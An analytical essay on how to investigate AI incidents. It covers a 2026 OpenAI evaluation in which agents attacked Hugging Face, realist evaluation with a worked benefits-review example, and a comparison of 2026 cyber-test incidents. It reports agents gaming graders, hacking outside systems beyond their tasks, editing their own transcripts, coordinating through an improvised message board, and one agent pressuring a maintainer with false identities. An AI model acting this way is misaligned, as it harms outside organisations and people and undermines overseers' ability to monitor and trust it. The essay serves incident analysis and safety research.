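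OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a joint report for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

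Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI later estimated that they covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied more transcripts, selected by whether an agent had used the board, which raised coverage of activity on the board to just over 90 per cent.

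No one could read so much text in six days, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught them overlooking data and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. The agents under investigation had also altered small parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total.

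OpenAI had much wider access, including to its training runs, security alerts and staff decisions, but it was investigating itself. It also agreed the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the safeguards were effective, and it could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

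The two reports agree on the main course of events, but this agreement deserves less weight because they are not independent. OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on the outside investigation when it wrote its own report.

Both reports give impossible tasks an important role. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a larger share of tasks, 30–40 per cent, were impossible, but they describe the same process, in which agents that could not succeed by the intended route looked for ways to cheat, came across one another's messages and worked together. Both reports also attribute most of the activity to an unreleased research model, and found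 little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated graders.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts seem to conflict on this point, and both can be true only if those logs and transcripts are different records.

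### Why the agents attacked

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. (A "motive" here means an aim that agents stated in their written reasoning.)

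Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Since nearly all the agents were labelled with both motives, these counts are only weak evidence of which mattered more. When the analysis agent had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. This suggests the scorer was the more common main motive, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 labels are also not independent evidence, since a single model's bias could affect them all.

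A better test is whether the agents still needed answers. To prove that an attack had worked, each agent had to submit a secret string of text. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce these strings without carrying out the attacks. The claim that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the strings therefore fails a hoop test. The agents kept going because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had.

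OpenAI's explanation could still be right if "solutions" means worked examples of the intended attack, which might have helped an agent satisfy the scorer it imagined. But many agents had already concluded that their own task had no such solution. An interest in the scorer better explains the behaviour of the agents in the outside sample, though different agents probably had different aims.

Keeping benchmark solutions off public websites would remove one reason for the attack if the agents were looking for answers, but would do little if they were trying to find out how OpenAI would mark their work. Removing impossible tasks should help in either case.

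In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the false assumption about the scorer was a cognitive error. This error cannot fully explain the incident, because agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. Contextual factors included the impossible tasks, the service where agents could leave messages, and the messages themselves. The system factors were in training, which only OpenAI could examine. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for using tools in unintended ways, and that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also believes that training with an approved collaboration tool had led agents to improvise their own communication channels.

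OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them joined the board. A full explanation should account for why these agents joined and why most did not. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to join when it allowed them to reason for longer, which is some evidence for its view that persistence contributed to the incident.

### Whether a proposed measure would have prevented it

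It is harder to establish what would have happened with a different safeguard. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the alert could have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it.

OpenAI had received a relevant alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the service that hosted the board, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

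A claim that monitoring would have prevented the attack therefore depends on several steps. Suppose the monitor had a 95 per cent chance of raising an alert, staff had a 90 per cent chance of reading that alert in time, and they then had a 60 per cent chance of stopping the run. The chance of prevention would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 51 per cent. Even a perfect monitor would raise this only to 54 per cent. In Cartwright's terms, the support factor is someone able and willing to stop the run.

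The draft regularity about human review requires the software to wait for the officer's decision, whereas at the time of the June alert the run continued unless somebody intervened. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. These changes to the default may matter more than the quality of the monitor.

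OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its commercial products make a large difference. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That may still be too little when one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others. If 20,000 agents were running and 5 per cent of them would otherwise have tried to compromise such systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 trying. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, so it could not have run the same test with them all on.

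OpenAI also applied its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, to transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. However, the agents were running without the reviewer during the incident. After a first refusal they would have done something else, and the transcripts don't show whether that would have been harmless.

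A stronger test would repeat the evaluation many times in a sealed environment, with and without the proposed measure. This is difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the model.

### Hindsight and the search for a root cause

Anyone who judges the decision of 27 June now knows what followed, so their judgement may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

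To judge the staff fairly, an investigator would need to know what they could see that day and how many similar alerts had been false alarms. If a hundred earlier alerts had all been harmless, letting the run continue was an understandable mistake, and replacing the people on call would not prevent the same mistake from happening again.

Mistakes made after 5 July are harder to excuse as obvious only in hindsight, because responders then knew how far the compromise had gone. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Yet an internal team had seen an agent use such a board in May, and responders had noted another in June. A CAST analyst would ask why this knowledge did not reach the leaders. Neither report settles that question, because OpenAI was still reviewing its process for responding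 to such incidents in August and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

Investigators also disagree about whether to look for a root cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. There is a good case for looking back to training, because if it rewards agents for getting round obstacles, closing one route may only lead them to look for another. Ezell and colleagues note that system factors can cause entire classes of incidents.

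Leveson argues that choosing a root cause is arbitrary, because every cause has earlier causes, and that investigators tend to stop at one that is easy to fix or blame. OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If the attack needed all three, removing any one would have prevented it, and this case alone gives no reason to call one of them the root cause.

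Calling training the root cause amounts to predicting that changing it would prevent more future incidents than changing the tasks or the network would. OpenAI's word "rare" is also a claim about other runs, and it fits poorly with its own finding that agents had been improvising message boards since May. Only evidence from more cases could settle either claim.

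## Realist evaluation: how context changes what a measure does

Realist evaluation is a method for working out why a measure succeeds in some settings and fails in others. The British social scientists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set it out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. They argued that evaluators should ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and how, instead of asking whether a programme works.

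Pawson and Tilley's argument starts from how programmes bring about change. *Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004), a later summary, compares two ways of protecting teeth. Fluoride in the water supply works on everyone who drinks it. A campaign for brushing twice a day works only on people who notice the advice, accept it and act on it. Most social programmes are like the campaign. They offer people resources, such as information or money, and the result depends on how people reason about those resources.

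Some safeguards on automated decisions work whatever the people involved think of them. For example, an agency can block its software from cancelling a payment until an officer enters a decision. But the officer's decision depends on how she sees the system and her job. The agency can give her the claimant's payslip, ten minutes to review the case and the authority to refuse, and she may still approve every penalty because she trusts the system or fears her manager.

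One measure can work through several mechanisms. In Pawson and Tilley's example, a school breakfast club might improve learning because hungry children get a meal, because it keeps them from wandering off before school, or because teachers can deal with problems before lessons start. It might also give pupils a place to plan misbehaviour. Which mechanisms operate depends on the context. If all the children have eaten at home, for example, the club cannot help by relieving hunger.

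Context includes more than location. For a prison education course, Pawson and Tilley count whether the prisoner is off drugs, whether he has a stable home to return to, whether anyone nearby will employ him, and whether the prison puts containment before learning. Two prisons that differ in these conditions could teach the same course and get different results.

### Generative causation

Realist evaluation rests on a generative view of causation. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Pleguezuelo, 2023) explains that interventions lead to particular outcomes in particular contexts because they trigger underlying mechanisms. A lower rate of wrong penalties in offices with human review is evidence that review caused the difference, but on the generative view, a causal explanation must also identify how review caused it. Pawson and Tilley compare mechanisms to the workings of a clock,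 which move the hands but are hidden from view.

A mechanism can also exist without having any effect. An officer who is good at spotting when a payslip contradicts a fraud finding keeps that ability when she moves to an office where officers can't see payslips, but it no longer prevents wrong penalties. Finding that review had no effect in her new office would not show that officers cannot catch errors. TASO's *Realist Evaluation*, a briefing from a British higher education body, quotes the 1997 book's formula for this: "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts".

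Realist evaluators write their findings as context-mechanism-outcome (CMO) statements. Pawson and Tilley give the example of property marking, in which householders put indelible tags on their belongings to deter burglars. It works better if most homes take part, burglars have few other targets, the community is small enough for police to trace stolen goods, and publicity persuades burglars that the risk of being caught has risen. Even then, it works only for a limited time. The draft regularity about human review is a CMO statement that also includes the kind of system and the period of observation.

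### Cameras in car parks

The best-known worked example is Tilley's (1993) *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, which examined surveillance camera schemes in six English towns and boroughs. A camera does not physically stop anyone from stealing a car, so it can reduce crime only by changing what people do. Tilley listed nine ways this might happen. For example, police might catch thieves on camera, or thieves might stay away for fear of being caught. Drivers who felt safer might use the car park more, and their presence might deter thieves. Signs about the cameras might remind drivers to lock their cars.

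These mechanisms work in different contexts. Arresting one thief could nearly end the thefts if that thief commits most of them, but will make little difference if hundreds of thieves commit one each. Cameras cannot attract many more drivers to a car park that commuters already fill by 8:30 a.m.

Crime fell after most of the installations. In Hull, thefts of cars dropped from 27 to 3 and thefts from cars from 38 to 9 between comparable periods, while the figures for the city centre as a whole hardly changed. In Bradford, thefts of cars fell by 43 per cent and thefts from cars by 68 per cent, and both rose in the surrounding streets.

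Tilley could rule out some explanations for the falls in car crime. Arrests were too rare to be the cause. Bradford's cameras had led to no arrests, and Lewisham's had led to none after 18 months, although recorded car crime there had dropped from 24 incidents to 6 over comparable months. Lewisham had three working cameras and a dummy, and the recordings were too poor to identify anybody. A busier car park could not explain the fall in Hull either, because daytime use had risen by only 8.5 per cent.

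Wolverhampton provided a more direct test. A single camera covered a leisure centre's car park during the day and the building's roof outside opening hours. In the part of the year for which Tilley knew when crimes had happened, crimes before 8 p.m. fell from 17 to 5 after the camera was installed, while later crimes rose from 5 to 8, as one would expect if thieves noticed where the camera was pointing. If the signs had worked by reminding drivers to lock their cars, evening crime should have fallen too. However, the numbers are small, and use of the leisure centre dropped by 28 per cent over the year.

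Deterrence is the most plausible explanation overall, though in Lewisham Tilley could not rule out that drivers had become more careful. Several car parks had also improved their lighting or fencing, so the cameras may not explain the whole effect. In Hartlepool, the advantage of the car parks with cameras shrank over time, and for thefts from cars it was clear for only nine months. Tilley suggests that the effect fades once thieves stop believing the cameras will get them caught.

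How a council should spend its money depends on how cameras reduce crime. If they work by leading to arrests, the council needs sharper pictures and more police, but if they work by deterring offenders, it may do better to publicise the occasional conviction.

### Human review taken through the method

Pawson and Tilley describe a four-stage research cycle in which the evaluator drafts theories of how the measure works, collects relevant evidence, tests the theories against the pattern of outcomes, and revises them.

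Suppose a benefits agency introduces human review of the penalties its software proposes, and the share of issued penalties that are wrong falls from 40 to 20 per cent. An evaluator could draft four rival statements about what review does:

- Error-catching: where officers see payslips that the system did not use, they refuse penalties that conflict with the payslips, so the share of wrong penalties falls.
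- Delay: where officers have too many cases, a queue builds up, so the agency issues fewer penalties, right and wrong alike.
- Deference: where officers see only the system's summary, they approve what it proposes, so little changes.
- Anticipation: where refusals embarrass the team that runs the software, the team puts forward only its stronger cases, so the share of wrong penalties falls before any officer looks at them.

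Each statement predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Wrong share of proposals | What officers do | Wrong share of penalties issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-catching | Unchanged | Refuse mostly wrong penalties | Falls |
| Delay | Unchanged | Leave many cases waiting | Unchanged |
| Deference | Unchanged | Refuse very few | Unchanged |
| Anticipation | Falls | Refuse very few | Falls |

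To compare these patterns with what happened, the agency needs a separate team to re-examine the proposed penalties, including those the officers refused. Suppose the software used to propose 1,000 penalties a month, of which 400 were wrong, and all 1,000 took effect. It now proposes 800 a month, of which 240 are wrong, and half of the 800 go to offices where officers can see payslips.

| Office | Proposed (wrong) | Refused (wrong) | Issued (wrong) | Wrong share of penalties issued |
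|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips | 400 (120) | 110 (100) | 290 (20) | 7% |
| Summary only | 400 (120) | 40 (12) | 360 (108) | 30% |
| Total | 800 (240) | 150 (112) | 650 (128) | 20% |

The share of proposals that were wrong fell from 40 to 30 per cent before officers saw the cases, which accounts for about half of the improvement. That fits anticipation, though the agency may just have improved its data in the same month. The officers account for the rest of the fall, all of it in the offices with payslips. In the other offices, 12 of the officers' 40 refusals (30 per cent) were correct, no better than if they had refused cases at random. No cases were left waiting, which rules out delay.

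The evaluator can now refine the statement about error-catching. Suppose officers who handled more than 60 cases a day issued nearly all of the payslip offices' 20 wrong penalties. She might then add a workload limit to the context. She would have to test the new condition in other offices, because she chose it after seeing these results.

These figures do not show why an officer refused a case. Pawson and Tilley advise interviewers to explain the theory to the people they interview, who can then correct it from experience. An officer might reply that she looks at payslips only when a claimant has phoned to complain, which would change both the mechanism and the advice to the agency. People may agree with a theory because they have just heard it, so it would be sensible to describe the rival theories too.

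All this requires good outcome data. The British government's guide to the method, *Realist Evaluation*, lists a lack of such data as one reason against using it. Public incident databases don't have this data, so an evaluator could use them to draft statements but not to test those statements in this way.

### Realist synthesis and the RAMESES standards

Realist synthesis applies the same reasoning to published studies. *RAMESES publication standards* (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013) describes how reviewers begin with a theory of how a class of measures is supposed to produce its results, then compare it with evidence of what happened in different settings. A conventional review might combine the results of many trials into one average effect, whereas a realist review tries to explain why the results differed and can also use interviews and administrative records.

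Pawson first described realist review in 2002, and a decade later Wong and colleagues found 35 published examples. Researchers were concerned about how rigorously some reviewers worked, and editors were unsure what a good realist review looked like. The RAMESES project therefore asked a panel of 37 experts what a published review should contain. After three rounds they agreed on 19 items, including how reviewers searched, why they included or excluded material, how they analysed it, and whether they changed their plans. *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations* (Wong, Westhorp and colleagues, 2016) used a similar panel to draw up reporting standards for new evaluations.

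The 2013 standards cover how to report a review but give no detailed guidance on conducting one. A review could meet all 19 standards and still draw a poor conclusion from weak studies. In September 2025, researchers were still developing a tool to assess the quality of reviews, and published their plan as *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)*.

### A synthesis of AI measures in government

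Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, used realist synthesis to study how public bodies put principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency into practice. They searched one database in March 2024 and found 1,301 documents. After screening abstracts, they read 89 studies in full and kept 21. Most of the 21 concern systems that support officials' decisions in fields such as welfare, immigration and public safety. One is about Robodebt. Because of the search date, the review offers little evidence about the AI agents that organisations have adopted since. Nine of the studies are from Scandinavia (including Finland), and few are from outside rich Western countries.

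The 21 studies described 75 interventions: 12 legal or policy measures, 25 internal governance measures, 16 forms of public or staff participation, and 22 technical measures. (The paper also gives the internal governance count as 24, but only 25 produces the stated total.) For each intervention, Gagua and colleagues recorded the context, mechanism and outcome, then linked them into chains. They found 14 intended outcomes involving accountability and 28 unintended accountability failures. These counts depend on what researchers chose to write about, so they do not mean that a new measure is twice as likely to damage accountability as to improve it.

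Audits appeared in three studies. In the Spanish and Dutch studies, where regulation and capacity were stronger, agencies acted before problems arose, and the audits supported accountability and fairness. They also added to the workload or shifted responsibility outside the agency. In the third, a Finnish study of a fragmented organisation, the audits made the system more visible to outsiders but did not make anyone answerable for it. Gagua and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, meaning that an organisation follows a procedure without commitment to its purpose. Impact assessments improved transparency and privacy while agencies were designing their systems, but these gains also faded once organisations began to care more about the paperwork than about acting on it.

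Training had mixed results too. In Indian, Dutch and Finnish studies of workplaces where staff knew little about AI and turnover was high, training helped staff interpret the systems' output. In American, Finnish and British studies, staff relied more on AI after training, and oversight weakened. This matters for human review because training is an obvious remedy when reviewers approve too much.

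Explanation tools, which show how a system reached its result, increased public trust where frontline staff had discretion and the public already had confidence in the authorities. Some Finnish municipal staff adapted the explanations for different audiences. Other staff, who had no technical background and little support, could neither explain the output nor act on it.

Gagua and colleagues propose three "dynamics" to explain these patterns. The first, organisational embeddedness, is how far a measure becomes part of people's roles and routines. For instance, a Finnish ethics board brought several disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data, whereas boards elsewhere lacked the power to enforce their advice.

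The second dynamic is about power and expertise. Technical staff often decided what an audit would cover or how a model would work, while people who knew the field had little influence. Developers' design choices can also leave officials with less to decide. An officer who reviews penalties one at a time may be able to refuse each wrong one but have no say over the rule that produces them.

The third is the relationship between trust and transparency. Information about a system helped people challenge it if they could interpret the information and had a way to object. Otherwise, it tended to make them rely on the system more. An agency that adds an explanation to its reviewers' screens could therefore issue more wrong penalties.

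### Whether the stated conditions separate success from failure

The review's summary tables list accountability as both a success and a failure of audits under the same context headings, "regulatory environment" and "organisational structure and capacity". The entry for training has the same problem. A heading such as "capacity" identifies a factor but not how much of it was present, so an agency cannot work out what to expect from the tables alone. The review's text is more specific and is worth testing separately.

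For audits, the text does report conditions that differ between the successes and the failure. The two successes had stronger regulation and capacity, and the failure occurred in a fragmented organisation. But with only three studies and several differences between them, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered. An agency with strong regulation and a fragmented structure could not tell whether to expect an audit to work.

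The meaning of "capacity" is also unclear. Gagua and colleagues group the Dutch study with settings that have stronger regulation and capacity when they discuss audits, but with settings that have low AI literacy when they discuss training. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agency had plenty of auditors and its other staff knew little about AI. A usable condition must specify whose capacity matters and for what task.

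The evidence on training is weaker. Training helped where literacy was low, but the findings include no contrasting context for the three studies in which it increased reliance on AI. In their discussion, Gagua and colleagues suggest that training did harm when nobody had adapted it to local capacity. They do not describe what adaptation would involve or show that the successful programmes had been adapted. An agency could not use this to predict whether a course for its reviewers would help.

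For explanation tools, three of the studies appear among both the successes and the failures. These findings may be consistent, because one study can cover several tools and groups of staff. The Finnish municipal study is the most promising, since it suggests that training and support accounted for the differences among people who worked in similar settings. To confirm this, a researcher would need to check which staff in the study had received support and whether they were the ones who used the explanations well.

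If "embedded" means that an audit changes what an agency does, then embedded audits are more effective by definition. The claim becomes testable if an observer can check whether an audit is embedded before the results are known. For example, the observer could check whether each audit finding has a named person who must respond to it by a set date, and whether that person has the authority to suspend the system.

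These problems stem partly from how the review was done. Gagua and colleagues derived their categories and dynamics from the 21 studies and did not test them on others. Their conclusion that the same measure can have opposite results is well supported, because a few clear examples are enough to establish it. The three dynamics are hypotheses about why this happens, and Gagua and colleagues say they are offering plausible explanations, not definitive causal relationships.

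### Objections to the method

Critics of realist evaluation complain that context and mechanism are hard to tell apart. Suppose an officer approves wrong penalties because she is afraid of being blamed for refusing a correct one. Her fear could be part of the context in which the agency introduced review, or part of the mechanism that made review fail. Wong and colleagues describe an intervention as altering the context, which then triggers mechanisms, so their account does not make the distinction easier.

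One answer is to ask whether the fear was there before the measure. If officers were already afraid of blame, the fear is part of the context, and the agency should deal with it before introducing review. If they became afraid because the agency started to record who had refused each penalty, the fear is part of the mechanism, and the agency should change how it runs the review. This test works within a single evaluation, but in a synthesis the reviewer depends on authors who may not have reported when the fear began.

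Coders may therefore disagree. Gagua and colleagues say that it was sometimes unclear whether a passage described a context or a mechanism, and that they often had to infer mechanisms that the original studies did not state. Their paper also gives two different lists of mechanisms, one with learning and adaptation and the other with the use of professional discretion in its place. They attribute a case of income averaging to a study of Canada, Poland and Finland, although the description fits the Australian study of Robodebt. Slips like these do not undermine the main finding, but they could change which conditions appear to go with success when a comparison rests on three studies.

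Gagua and colleagues reviewed one another's work and returned to the sources repeatedly, but report no measure of agreement between coders. Two people could code the same studies separately and publish how often they agreed, as Jiao and colleagues did for a simpler coding task. A realist synthesis with low agreement could still be useful, and readers would know which of its chains to distrust.

A more serious objection is that an evaluator who already knows the results can nearly always find a context that seems to explain them. Gagua and colleagues used seven broad types of context. Imagine that each type had been marked as favourable or unfavourable in each of the three audit studies by tossing a coin. The chance that a given type would be favourable in both successes and unfavourable in the failure is 1/8. The chance that at least one of the seven would fit perfectly is

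1 − (7/8)⁷ = 61%.

With ten studies instead of three, the chance of a perfect fit by luck would be

1 − (1 − 1/1024)⁷ = 0.7%.

The calculation shows why a perfect fit among three cases is weak evidence. It treats contexts as if they varied at random, like coin tosses, which real contexts don't, and Gagua and colleagues had reasons from the studies for the conditions they chose.

The car-park study is open to the same criticism. Gill and Turbin, who evaluated cameras in two shops, note that Tilley applied the method to the car parks retrospectively. Tilley acknowledged that this limited him to data other people had happened to collect, and he recommended that future evaluators specify the mechanism and the expected pattern of outcomes before they begin.

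Pawson and Tilley accept that there will always be further explanations that nobody has considered. They say an evaluator can attribute a result to a mechanism when the mechanism "makes sense of" the pattern of outcomes, and that she should eliminate as many rival explanations as she can. Making sense of the pattern is too generous a test, since several theories can do so, and the standard's value comes from eliminating rivals. The absence of arrests in Bradford and Lewisham was good evidence because there could have been plenty of arrests, which would have supported a different theory.

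### Whether a randomised trial can be realist

The most persistent argument is about randomised trials, in which researchers assign a measure to some people or offices by lot and compare them with the rest. According to TASO, Pawson and Tilley argued in their 1997 book that such experiments are flawed because they try to control for differences between groups and so strip out the context. Fifteen years after the two first made this case, Tilley described himself as "largely unrepentant" and restated it, using the example of a review of Scared Straight and similar programmes, which send young people on prison visits to deter them from crime.

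Bonell et al., in *Realist randomised controlled trials*, accept that evaluators have sometimes used trials badly to study complex health programmes, but propose trials that would answer realist questions. Marchal et al. dispute that a trial can be realist at all. Part of this disagreement is philosophical. If a trial can only show that two groups differed, it cannot identify a generative mechanism. The case for trials is stronger on the practical question of whether randomisation helps to test a context-mechanism-outcome statement.

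In the earlier example of 100 benefit offices, review helped where officers saw payslips and did equal harm where they saw only a summary. A trial that assigned review at random and reported a single average would show no effect, which is the kind of result Pawson and Tilley object to. If the researchers instead assigned offices at random to no review, review with a summary, or review with payslips, they would expect about 40, 60 and 20 wrong penalties per 1,000 claimants, respectively. Because offices got payslips at random, a difference between the last two groups would be good evidence that the payslips caused it. In a comparison of existing offices, the ones with payslips might also have the best managers, which could explain the difference.

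The three rates would not explain why review with a summary did harm. The researchers would also need to record how often managers telephoned claimants, and to interview some managers, to find out whether they had stopped checking because they trusted the reviewers. A trial can include that work if its designers think of the mechanism beforehand.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a country's welfare law or its public's trust in government, and it would be unethical to cause serious harm to learn whether a safeguard prevents it. To study such conditions, they have to compare cases that already differ.

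## Comparing a few incidents

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had targeted real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Researchers can't compare these accounts directly because each organisation decided what to include. For example, one describes how its models reasoned, while another says little more than that a contractor made a mistake.

The political scientist Alexander George developed structured, focused comparison in the 1970s and later set it out in a book with Andrew Bennett. The method is structured because the researcher writes her questions in advance and asks all of them about every case. It is focused because the questions cover only what her purpose requires. If she cannot find an answer, she records the gap.

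Suppose an analyst wants to learn which controls would stop models under test from affecting outsiders. She would ask whether the testers meant the model to have internet access and how they noticed the problem. She would ignore the models' test scores, however well documented. To learn whether newer models behave better, she would need to ask different questions about the same incidents.

### The 2026 test incidents

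In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models doing such exercises gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had left the internet connection open.

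Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests by Irregular. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as brief and vague. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

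The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. Across ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used false identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

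| Question | Anthropic | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the testers intend internet access? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who ran the test? | Anthropic with Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | AISI |
| When did it happen? | From April 2026 (a fourth incident in January) | Not stated | May 2026 | 25–28 July 2026 |
| How did anyone detect it? | A review of old transcripts | Not stated | Not stated | Security monitoring of outgoing data |
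| When did the public learn of it? | 30 July, six days after detection | 5 August | 18 September, about four months after the test | By 4 August, about a week after detection |
| What changed? | More monitoring of transcripts, more checks on contractors | Not stated | Irregular changed its testing process | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

Asking the same question about every case can correct a misleading contrast. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini stopped once it realised the companies were real and that Claude did not, but Anthropic's first three incidents involved three models that behaved differently. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent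 with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The row on detection suggests that monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice an incident. AISI noticed the activity within three days and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, whereas Anthropic found its April incidents in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything themselves. However, one agent's conspicuous data transfers triggered AISI's alert, and a less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed for longer.

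### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to infer causes from comparisons. With the method of agreement, a researcher takes cases with the same outcome and looks for the one condition they all share. With the method of difference, she takes two cases with different outcomes and looks for the one condition in which they differ.

Both methods can mislead when causes combine or when an outcome has more than one route. Suppose reviewers of welfare penalties catch errors only if they can see payslips and also have time to read them. Four offices use the same software:

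| Office | Reviewers see payslips | Reviewers have time | Reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | No |

A researcher who applies the method of difference to offices A and B will conclude that time matters. If she compares A with C, she will conclude that payslips matter, and if she compares C with D, that extra time makes no difference. Each result is correct for its pair, but none shows that an office needs both payslips and time.

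The method of agreement leads to the wrong conclusion for offices B and C. A researcher looking for a shared cause of failure would rule out missing payslips, because B had payslips, and lack of time, because C had time. Those were the real causes, but the researcher might blame the software, which the offices have in common. Researchers use the term equifinality when different causes can lead to the same outcome. Qualitative comparative analysis uses truth tables to keep track of combinations of causes.

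Mill recognised both problems and doubted that his methods suited the study of society. In a chapter of *The Case for Case Studies* (edited by Widner, Woolcock and Ortega Nieto, 2022), Tommaso Pavone adds that the methods can miss processes that depend on the order or pace of events. For instance, two offices might both obtain payslips, but one might receive them only after its reviewers had decided.

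In the 2026 incidents, the method of agreement picks out internet access, because every model had it. This explains very little, since reaching an outside system requires a connection, which makes internet access almost part of the definition of the incident. Internet access was also present in the 112 AISI runs in which no agent did anything unsanctioned. Like oxygen in house fires, it is a trivially necessary condition, meaning that the outcome never occurs without it, but it is so common elsewhere that it does not distinguish the cases with the outcome from the rest.

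Removing a trivial condition can still prevent the outcome. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, which should prevent a repeat if the connection really is closed. But Anthropic and Irregular had both previously believed, wrongly, that it was closed. Isolation may also cause a test to underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who use the internet.

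The method of agreement also excludes misconfiguration, a useful cause to identify, because it is not common to all the cases. AISI had not made a mistake about internet access, but a correct configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. The outcome came about in two ways, and a remedy for one would not have prevented the other.

To measure what the models could do, Anthropic and AISI had also both switched off safeguards that are on for ordinary users. Anthropic says these safeguards would have blocked its models' behaviour. Comparing these cases can't test that claim, because the safeguards were off in all of them.

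### Cases with a common source

Similar disclosures from competing developers may share a cause, in which case they are not separate pieces of evidence. By September there were four, including OpenAI's (2026) report on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website in a test by Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published before Google's case became public, attributes the disclosures to one underlying issue and says they "are not materially separate incidents". Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for an exercise without realising that it matched a real website, and models from several developers then attacked that site.

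Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios. The same contractor was involved in all three incidents.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such clustering removes. If *n* cases come in clusters of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical), the effective number of cases is

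*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

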